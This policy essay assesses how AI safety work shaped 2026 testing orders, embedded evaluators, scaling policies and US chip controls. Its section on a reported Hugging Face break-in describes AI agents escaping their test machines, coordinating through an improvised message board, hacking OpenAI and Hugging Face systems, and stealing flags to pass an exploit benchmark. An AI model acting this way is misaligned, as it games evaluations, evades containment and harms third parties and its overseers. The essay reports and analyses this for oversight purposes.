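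The order that came out on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), was milder. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any licensing requirement.

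Officials may have borrowed this design, which combines a set of tests, a threshold and access before release, from the safety community. The companies had been offering governments pre-release access since the Bletchley summit. CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic already had testing agreements with CAISI, so the order mostly extended existing practice to more agencies.

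But an intelligence agency hardly needs outside advice to ask for early access to a hacking tool. The order covers only hacking, and it puts the NSA in charge of the threshold while giving the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, only a consulting role. If the safety community's institutions had been essential, they would probably have a larger role. Most likely, the government would have begun testing in 2026 anyway, and the existing agreements made it quicker and easier for companies to accept.

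The safety community probably had more to do with the warning that came before the order. Officials learned about Mythos because its developer measured what the model could do and told them before releasing it widely. If a less careful company had built it first, officials might have learned about it from a wave of attacks, and the government might well have responded with the licences that one official, Kevin Hassett, had suggested, rather than a voluntary scheme.

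Voluntary testing also gave opponents of regulation an argument. A draft of the order had given the government 90 days for reviews, and Trump dropped plans to sign it in May. According to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, his adviser David Sacks had reportedly told him that companies were already cooperating and that federal reviews could slow them down. The period then shrank to 30 days. It is impossible to say how much this argument mattered compared with Sacks's other one, about competition with China, but the safety community had worked for much of the cooperation he cited.

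### The break-in at Hugging Face

The order applies when a developer is preparing to share a model. The most serious known accident in AI testing happened a month later and mainly involved a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July the company was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a flag. The models worked as agents on computers that were supposed to be isolated. They had weaker safeguards than the versions customers use, because OpenAI wanted to learn what they could do. Besides attacking their assigned targets, agents got onto the internet, communicated through an improvised message board, and broke into OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mostly looking for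 ways to pass the test.

The design of the evaluation made this more likely. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some of these may have had no known solution. The 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Most agents had already obtained their flag by cheating. They had read online that the grader would also check how they found it, and kept hacking. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the extra hacking could not raise their scores.

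Testing was not the only cause. Agents had been leaving one another messages during ordinary training since May, and had also reached the internet that month. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common over one training run, and that training had rewarded them. A model that behaved this way would have been dangerous in any job that gave it enough freedom. But few jobs require a model to break into systems with reduced safeguards and no acceptable way to give up, as this testing did.

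The evaluation did not detect the problem either. A score on ExploitGym measures how many flags a model finds, so an agent that stole its answers could score well. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own models only after a security alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed an intrusion. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model could not have caught the problem either, because the behaviour arose much earlier. Apollo was seeking the wider access it recommended, but the dates support its argument.

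The known damage was limited. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. OpenAI delayed some of its training runs and tightened its controls. It also let two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher investigate on its premises for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. One of the three, writing on the AI risk blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last.

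So far, testing has probably done more good than harm. It first showed the public what Mythos could do, and even the break-in exposed a dangerous tendency while the damage was small. But that balance could change quickly. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and each new model makes an escape more dangerous. METR (2026) announced in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, but it will also have to test future models.

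OpenAI would very likely have tested its models' hacking skills for commercial and security reasons alone. If the safety community therefore gets little credit for the existence of such tests, it should also get little blame when one goes wrong, as in the break-in. It bears more responsibility for the idea that testers should push a model to its limits with safeguards reduced, which is sound advice only if the model can't get out of the test environment.

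### Testers inside the companies

Public alarm after the incident did more to get outside evaluators access to the companies than years of argument had. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Both companies also signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with independent evaluators.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team of six would have company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that its own risk staff use. It compared the team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in certain categories, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

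OpenAI followed on 16 November with narrower agreements, which *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out. The agreements were with Apollo and METR, as well as Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire, an interpretability company.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether safeguards would notice |
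| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor models |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Goodfire | Models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The pilots are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. If an employee contacts Apollo's team without OpenAI's advance approval, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive discussion. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo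 to leave out confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any omission affects its conclusions.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes her as saying that conversations with employees "help you find your blind spots." OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Both can be right, but the arrangement still falls well short of what OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

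A more basic objection is that the testers are too close to the companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, and that METR has no power over Anthropic that Anthropic can't take back. This is a fair description of METR's authority, and the bank comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, since a bank can't dismiss its regulator. The objection is less persuasive as a reason to do without METR, because the same small circle that makes the testers look compromised supplied most of the people able to do the work. Without them, companies might have hired consultants, and Anthropic has also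 engaged Accenture.

METR's first major report after the October announcement shows that access can lead to influential findings but not to full publication of the evidence. Earlier in the year, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies had shared their best internal models and approved which confidential details METR could publish. In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It found a significant effect, which alarmed people in the field and led to calls for new regulation. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this assessment, although three weeks earlier it had announced a right to remove only narrow categories. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic left the main conclusions alone but removed most of the evidence METR had found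 most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, and for now legislators do too. Byrne (2026), who chairs a House of Commons committee, writes in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that Anthropic declined to give the committee the full text. On 4 December he asked again, this time for a copy in confidence, and gave the company a week to reply.

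## Have developers' safety frameworks changed what the developers did?

Developers use their safety frameworks to decide in advance which test results would be alarming and how they would respond. Anthropic's framework led it to prepare costly safeguards against biological weapons months before it released a model that might need them. Lawmakers in California and Europe also drew on the frameworks. But no developer is publicly known to have stopped a training run because a test crossed a threshold in its framework, and Anthropic's promise to stop is much weaker than it was in 2023.

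### How a framework is meant to work

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) is an early account of such policies, and it credits Christiano with much of the intellectual content. Under such a policy, a developer names a dangerous capability, the tests that would give early warning of it, and the safeguards needed to handle a model that had it. If a model reaches the capability threshold before the safeguards are ready, the developer pauses until they are. The developer also lets outsiders check that it is keeping these commitments.

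In METR's example, a developer has a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer can't deploy the model, even internally, unless it can stop users, including its own staff, from getting that help. It must also be able to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If it can't, it has to secure the weights as well as it can and stop developing further models with that capability.

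Anthropic had published its own policy a week earlier, on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) called it "a public commitment to a concrete framework for managing these risks". The policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic classified its models at the time as ASL-2. A model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse would need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

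Tests only give early warning if they come often enough. Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines raw computation with improvements in method. It wanted its warning line to be a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model just short of the line at one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 (6/4) below the dangerous level. In practice, Anthropic couldn't measure this margin with confidence. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

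METR foresaw that frameworks could backfire if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued. It suggested that a developer in that position might keep going once it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe.

The frameworks appealed to people partly because those who disagreed about the danger could still agree on what to do if it appeared. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that making further scaling depend on tests was a far more concrete proposal than a general call for a pause. METR, however, expected voluntary commitments to be too weak on their own and did not want them to replace regulation.

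### From one company to sixteen

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which rated models from low to critical in four areas, including hacking. OpenAI would release only models that rated medium or lower once safeguards were in place. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

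Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls his theory of how good practices spread the "race to the top". In his account, quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he asks recruits who joined because of one of Anthropic's responsible practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, because Anthropic also draws its rivals into a faster race to build superintelligence, and he considers even its best practices inadequate.

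Competition for staff may help to explain OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's early frameworks. Government pressure better explains the later ones. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in February 2025, as the deadline arrived. Governments also played some part from the beginning. Before the Bletchley summit in 2023, Britain asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, and Anthropic used its answer, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, to urge every frontier developer to adopt a similar policy.

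Without the safety community, companies would still have had launch reviews and lists of forbidden uses. It is much less likely that anyone else would have proposed a conditional pause in training, because customers don't ask for one.

### The ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The safeguards included tighter security for the model's weights and classifiers that monitored conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

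Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them. That was enough under its policy, even though Anthropic had not established that the model was that dangerous. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that from October 2024 the company had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The earlier policy had relied on tests chosen in advance, under which an ambiguous result could have left Opus 4 with weaker protection.

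The safeguards were also ready when Anthropic needed them. In October 2024, seven months before the release, Anthropic said it planned to have classifiers check conversations as they happened, other software review them afterwards, and staff respond quickly to new jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model past its safeguards. To protect the weights, it planned to require several people to approve access and to plant decoy copies that would expose intruders.

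In early 2025 Anthropic reported that one version of its classifiers had cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model. Few customers would pay for the added computation. Anthropic published its plans before the decision, and the reason it gave for the decision matches the rule, so this is the best public case of a framework causing a developer to act.

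The rival explanation is that Anthropic's staff worried about biological weapons and would have built the safeguards anyway. OpenAI applied stronger biological safeguards to its ChatGPT agent that July, as a precaution under its own framework, but this fits either explanation because OpenAI also employed people who worried about these risks. My rough estimate is that without a framework, some filters for weapons questions would probably have arrived at about the same time, and the more expensive protections perhaps a year later.

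Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard shortly before having to meet it. Eight days before the release, it removed the requirement to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic described the revision as minor. The timing suggests that it could not have met the old standard by the release date, though Anthropic did not give this reason in its log.

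### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic decided to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. This had larger consequences than any other release decision it has made public, but Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the model's system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

Hacking was the main reason for holding the model back, but the policy had no threshold for it. Its four thresholds covered known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by the AI system itself, and automated research. Anthropic judged that catastrophic risk in these areas remained low. For new chemical and biological weapons, it thought the risk would have been low even if it had released the model to everyone. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, had covered hacking since 2023, so a similar model there would have come under a written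 threshold.

Anthropic still behaved much as a framework would have required. It held Mythos Preview back while it worked on safeguards, then in June released Fable 5 to the public with hacking requests blocked and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for trusted partners. Years of working under the RSP may have made that sequence feel natural. But Anthropic would probably have restricted Mythos Preview without any framework, because releasing it freely would have risked lawsuits, government intervention and a wave of attacks on its own customers.

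As another precaution, while the model was still unknown to the public, Anthropic for the first time spent 24 hours reviewing a model's alignment before giving staff wide access. Anthropic said it did this because of early signs that the model was strong. Staff got access on 24 February, the day a much looser version of the RSP took effect.

The RSP did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of how the new model changed its assessment of risk. Anthropic included one in the system card, but *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company missed the deadline. Whether it did depends partly on when the model counted as publicly deployed.

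The discussion also exposed a problem for any framework built on thresholds: a threshold can't trigger a pause if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. Mythos Preview had got top marks on many of the objectively scored tests, so Anthropic relied more on trends and staff impressions. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

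### The six-week training delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He explained, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that Anthropic had decided the next generation required better alignment and security than the company had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

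This looks like the pause that METR had proposed, since training waited for safeguards. But version 3.0 of the RSP, adopted that February, committed Anthropic to delay in only two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In the first, Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model. In the second, it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, could make a strong case for its safety. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes the first situation unlikely.

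Anthropic had clarified in April that it was still free to pause whenever it saw fit, and it most likely used that discretion when it chose to delay. The RSP may have influenced the security and alignment standards Amodei had in mind, but he did not mention a threshold when he explained the decision.

The 42-day delay probably did little to postpone dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the postponement as a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continued during the delay, and Anthropic can use whatever it learns in that time to improve the delayed model.

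Amodei called six weeks very substantial, and it is by his measure, which was how far the delay set Anthropic back. A company that leads its rivals by three months would lose half its lead in a six-week delay. Lifland was measuring how much time the delay gained for everyone else. He expected more from another of Amodei's promises, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new model for AI research. In the group's model, if Anthropic kept this up as AI research became automated, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

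A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had really delayed anything, since it might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would expose such a deception. Outsiders can't tell whether there was a real delay without Anthropic's original training schedule.

OpenAI also paused training in 2026, but only after an accident. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to do so. Safety frameworks were supposed to make pacing predictable and verifiable. When Anthropic announced some earlier, temporary changes of pace, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed such pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

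### How the promise to pause weakened

In 2023 Anthropic considered the most notable part of its policy to be its "commitment to pause the scaling" or delay deployment when its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) began with a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this promise with recommendations for the whole industry and added that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

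Other rules changed too, and some became stricter:

| Subject | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause | Delay only in the two situations that depend on competitors (2026) |
| Longest gap between full rounds of tests | Three months | Six months (2024) |
| Model able to spread and survive on its own | Stronger safeguards | More tests and faster preparation (2024) |
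| Safeguards for future models | Specific lists of controls | A strong argument that the risk is contained (2026) |
| Report on the overall risk from all models | None | Every three to six months (2026) |

Anthropic said it made the main change because one company can't control the total risk. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

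METR's 2023 plan for the same situation put more pressure on the developer, because the promise stayed in place and a company that broke it had to admit that its work was unsafe. Anthropic withdrew the promise beforehand but kept part of METR's idea. If Anthropic ever goes ahead with a dangerous model mainly because competitors' models are dangerous too, it must explain this in a public report and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company.

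Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR frame its proposal and now works at Anthropic, defended the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself. Admitting the limits of a promise is better than quietly breaking it, but the old promise was useful mainly because breaking it would have been embarrassing, and Anthropic removed that deterrent before the promise had been tested. The new wording is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed and which made no exception for developers whose rivals are careless.

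OpenAI had loosened its framework in April 2025, reserving the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Two companies with different leaders weakened their promises for much the same reason, which suggests that competition mattered more than either company's character.

### A template for lawmakers

Lawrence Chan, who helped write METR's proposal, concluded from experience in April 2026 that its central idea, that developers would halt when tests revealed danger, was unlikely to work. Most companies had written looser policies than Anthropic's, many of which didn't mention ending a deployment. He thought that xAI had plausibly broken its policy already and that even Anthropic had retreated from the original plan.

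Chan's verdict is fair for the voluntary pause, but frameworks did better at giving governments practice for regulation, which METR had also hoped they would do. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, argues in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The claim is strongest for SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. Developers have to explain their thresholds, tests and safeguards, and publish their reasons for any major change. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

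In Europe, the link between company frameworks and regulation is clearer for the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act than for the Act itself. Negotiators agreed the Act's main terms in December 2023, less than three months after Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy. The code came out in July 2025, when there were about a dozen company frameworks to draw on. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to define levels of risk, test their models against them and send regulators a report on each model. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet the Act's binding duties.

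Lawmakers might have written similar rules without the companies' examples. METR noted in 2023 that a California state senator and Britain's technology secretary were already discussing responsible scaling. But the idea came from the same small circle that advised the companies, so without the whole safety community, there would probably have been neither company examples nor discussions among lawmakers. Lawmakers would then have had to adapt risk plans from other industries, and might have left out tests for dangerous capabilities.

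The laws also preserve some of the frameworks' weaknesses. California lets each developer choose its own thresholds, so a company with a weak framework can still comply with the law as long as it publishes the framework. Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate compliance framework, so it can loosen the RSP without affecting them. The European code comes closer to the original promise. Its signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agree to continue developing or selling a model only if they themselves judge its risks acceptable. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to challenge that judgement and impose fines under the Act.

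## Did research funded for AI safety cause the US chip controls?

In October 2022 the US government used export law to stop China from buying the chips that train advanced AI. Export law applies to everyone, unlike a safety framework, which binds only the company that wrote it. Several of the policy's designers had developed their ideas at a think tank launched with an AI safety grant. Without that grant, the ban on AI chips would probably have come about a year later, but the restrictions on chipmaking machines would very likely have come anyway. It is much less clear that the controls made AI safer.

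### What the controls did

The rules of 7 October 2022 covered chips and the machines that make them. According to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a chip fell under the ban if it could both perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Officials wanted to catch the chips that companies wire together in data centres to train large models, while still letting China buy powerful chips for video games. A seller could apply for a licence, but the Commerce Department would normally refuse it.

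Most of these chips never enter the United States. Nvidia designs them in California, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and a Chinese buyer could have them shipped straight from Taiwan. To cover such sales, the government used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods made abroad if they are the direct product of American technology or software, or were made with American equipment. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, point out that every chip factory uses at least some American equipment. The ban therefore covered every sufficiently powerful AI chip in the world, including any that a foreign rival to Nvidia might design. A factory that ignored the ban risked losing access to American equipment.

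The rules on chipmaking equipment aimed to keep China from making such chips itself. American companies could no longer sell China the equipment for making processors with features of about 16 nanometres or smaller, a level the industry had reached in the mid-2010s. American citizens needed a licence to help run factories that made these processors, and Chinese equipment makers lost access to American parts.

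But the government did not apply the foreign direct product rule to these machines. Rasser and Wolf warned that one Japanese and one Dutch company could supply substitutes for some of the banned American tools within months. The policy therefore depended on persuading Japan and the Netherlands to join, and both agreed in January 2023.

### From a grant to the White House

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Open Philanthropy thought national security officials often cared too much about technological superiority, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races more likely. It wanted officials to get better advice. Its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) does not list chip controls among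 the reasons for the grant. CSET's first director was Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, and its founding team included Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown academic who studied cybersecurity. Two more grants in 2021 added about $47 million.

CSET's researchers soon concluded that chipmaking machines were China's weak point. In December 2019, CSET published a proposal by Saif Khan for the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to restrict lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, estimated that denying China a wider range of machines would cut its share of the world's chipmaking capacity from 15.2% to 10.6%. Adjusted for chip quality, its share would fall from 3% to 0.2%. Flynn had come from the Centre for the Governance of AI, so this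 paper was linked to the safety community through him as well as through its funding.

Khan and Flynn wanted democracies to keep selling chips to China for peaceful commercial use, because a general ban would send Chinese customers to Chinese factories. In CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (January 2021), Khan still argued for keeping China dependent on imported chips. Buchanan went a little further in a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The U.S. has AI competition all wrong*, where he suggested that policymakers consider restricting "certain processors or manufacturing equipment".

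The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018, was also working on this question, and Matheny was one of its commissioners. Its 750-page report in 2021 recommended export controls on China. Chris McGuire, who led research there, told The Wire China, a news magazine, that his group had seen a chokepoint in the chip supply chain and that the Trump administration had shown how to use it. Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS considered CSET and the NSCAI the two most influential institutions outside government on this policy.

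By 2021 Buchanan, Khan, Matheny and McGuire had all joined the Biden administration, along with Tarun Chhabra, who had also written on chip controls at CSET. The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that the group had instructions to start work on controls on chipmaking machines as early as the presidential transition. With the backing of Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, they then extended the plan to AI chips. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect who got the other departments to cooperate. Matheny left in 2022 to run RAND, a think tank that later contributed to the 2023 executive order on AI.

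President Biden had approved the controls by early 2022. That August, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded by firing missiles into the waters around the island. The same month, the US government privately told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell its two best AI chips to China. A former official said the crisis made steps already under way more urgent. Since the approval came first, the crisis can explain the timing of the announcement but not the decision. Officials also wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy the H100, a much stronger chip that Nvidia was about to mass-produce.

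The group published the main ideas before entering government and then helped turn them into rules, which is stronger evidence than most claims of policy influence have. Most of the inside account comes from people who are proud of the policy, but the dates of the group's papers can be checked without relying on their memories.

The evidence that the grant contributed to the controls is weaker than the evidence that the people did. Matheny already had a strong reputation in Washington, which was one of Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding him, and Buchanan already worked at Georgetown. Either might have entered the White House without CSET. Khan seems less likely to have done his detailed work on the chip supply chain without a think tank to pay for it.

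### Machines: a policy already under way

The first Trump administration had begun to restrict China's access to chip technology before CSET had said much about it. In 2019 it required licences for sales of American technology to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. The requirement had little effect, because suppliers argued that goods shipped from other countries were not American exports. In 2020 the administration therefore used the foreign direct product rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. It also put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on a trade blacklist and pressed the Netherlands to block sales of the most advanced lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

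Khan and Flynn praised the Dutch refusal to renew ASML's export licence as a "commendable start" to their approach, so their paper can't have caused it. Biden's officials also give Trump's team credit. Alan Estevez ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces the controls. In The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, he describes a "continuity of action" between the two administrations. Sullivan says in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* that the Trump administration pioneered this kind of restriction.

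Other think tanks were looking at chipmaking technology. CNAS's *Countering China's Technonationalism* (2020), published in the same month as Khan and Flynn's paper, called for a new approach to high-end technology exports and used the chip industry as its example. CSIS's *AI Export Controls for National Security*, written while Mark Esper was Trump's defence secretary, named chipmaking machines as perhaps the best opportunity for control.

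Without CSET, the government might have kept adding companies to blacklists for another year or so before restricting machines for the whole country. A much longer delay is hard to believe, given how many people wanted the policy and how far it had already progressed.

### AI chips: a less obvious step

The ban on AI chips had much less precedent. When the United States imposed it, no other country controlled exports of such chips, because the chips had so many ordinary commercial uses. Doug O'Laughlin, president of the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis, told The Wire China that one of the biggest surprises was that America would not sell China AI chips at all.

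The idea still had other possible sources. In 2015 the Obama administration had stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres. The centres got them anyway through shell companies, which is a good argument for banning sales to the whole country. A paper from Johns Hopkins APL, a defence research laboratory, described limiting China's access to some high-end AI chips as sensible. And once ChatGPT had drawn wide attention to AI, members of Congress who wanted a harder line on China would surely have noticed that Chinese buyers were getting Nvidia's chips.

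However, if the ban had been delayed by a few years, it might never have happened, because Nvidia would have been harder to overrule. The company was worth about $500 billion when Biden's staff were preparing the controls, and the October 2022 rules caught it off guard. By late 2025 it was worth $5 trillion, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, could take his case directly to the president.

Suppose that, without anyone from CSET in government, the chip ban would have come in October 2023 with probability 0.4, in October 2024 with probability 0.3, and not at all by October 2026 with probability 0.3. Counting the last case as a four-year delay, the expected shift is

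0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2 years.

The effect is smaller if we remove only the grant, because McGuire came from the NSCAI and some of CSET's staff might have reached the White House without it. If there is a 50% chance that they would still have pushed the ban through on the same schedule, the grant's share falls to 1.1 years. These probabilities are guesses, and more than half of the total comes from the 0.3 chance that there would have been no ban.

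Bringing the chip ban forward by a year kept few chips out of China at first, because the ban had a large loophole. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how Nvidia designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that exchanged data at 400 and 300 gigabytes a second, below the limit of 600. Chinese companies could buy them legally until October 2023. The earlier ban was valuable mainly because it gave later officials a rule to tighten, so they did not have to win the whole argument again.

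### What the officials were worried about

The government's public reasons were military. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) cites weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions, autonomous military systems and human rights abuses. Estevez, a former defence official, still gives much the same account. He compares denying China the best chips with having better radar.

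In a September 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra says language model development was also a big focus in 2022. He says officials talked about nuclear modelling because it was the easiest thing for people to understand. It was a real use of the chips, he adds, but too small for export controls to affect much. Sullivan also says his team was convinced before ChatGPT that AI would transform "basically everything".

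Buchanan says in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, that the chip controls were justified without any assumptions about artificial general intelligence. But he says his own conviction came from the scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve predictably with more computing power. He calls the 2020 paper on them by Dario Amodei's team at OpenAI probably the strongest technical signal.

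These accounts conflict less than they first appear to. A few officials expected AI to become extremely powerful, and they argued for the controls on grounds that colleagues who did not expect this could accept. But they were recalling this after events had made their early interest in AI look wise, and Chhabra now works for Anthropic, which lobbies for strict controls.

Buchanan's account also suggests a way the safety community could have influenced the controls without the grant. Scaling research by Amodei's safety team at OpenAI persuaded at least one future White House official that computing power mattered most. But none of the officials describes the controls as a way to prevent AI systems from escaping human control, the danger that most worried the safety community.

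### Loopholes, repairs and reversals

The controls changed almost every year, as officials closed gaps and then, under Trump, opened some of them again.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | The US bans the A800 and H800 and extends the rules to Chinese companies' facilities abroad |
| December 2024 | It restricts the fast memory that AI chips need, and more foreign-made machines |
| January 2025 | In its last days, the Biden administration issues a licensing system for AI chip sales worldwide |
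| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it has rescinded the worldwide system |
| August 2025 | It agrees to let Nvidia sell the H20, a weaker chip, to China in return for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | It announces that Nvidia may sell China the much stronger H200 |

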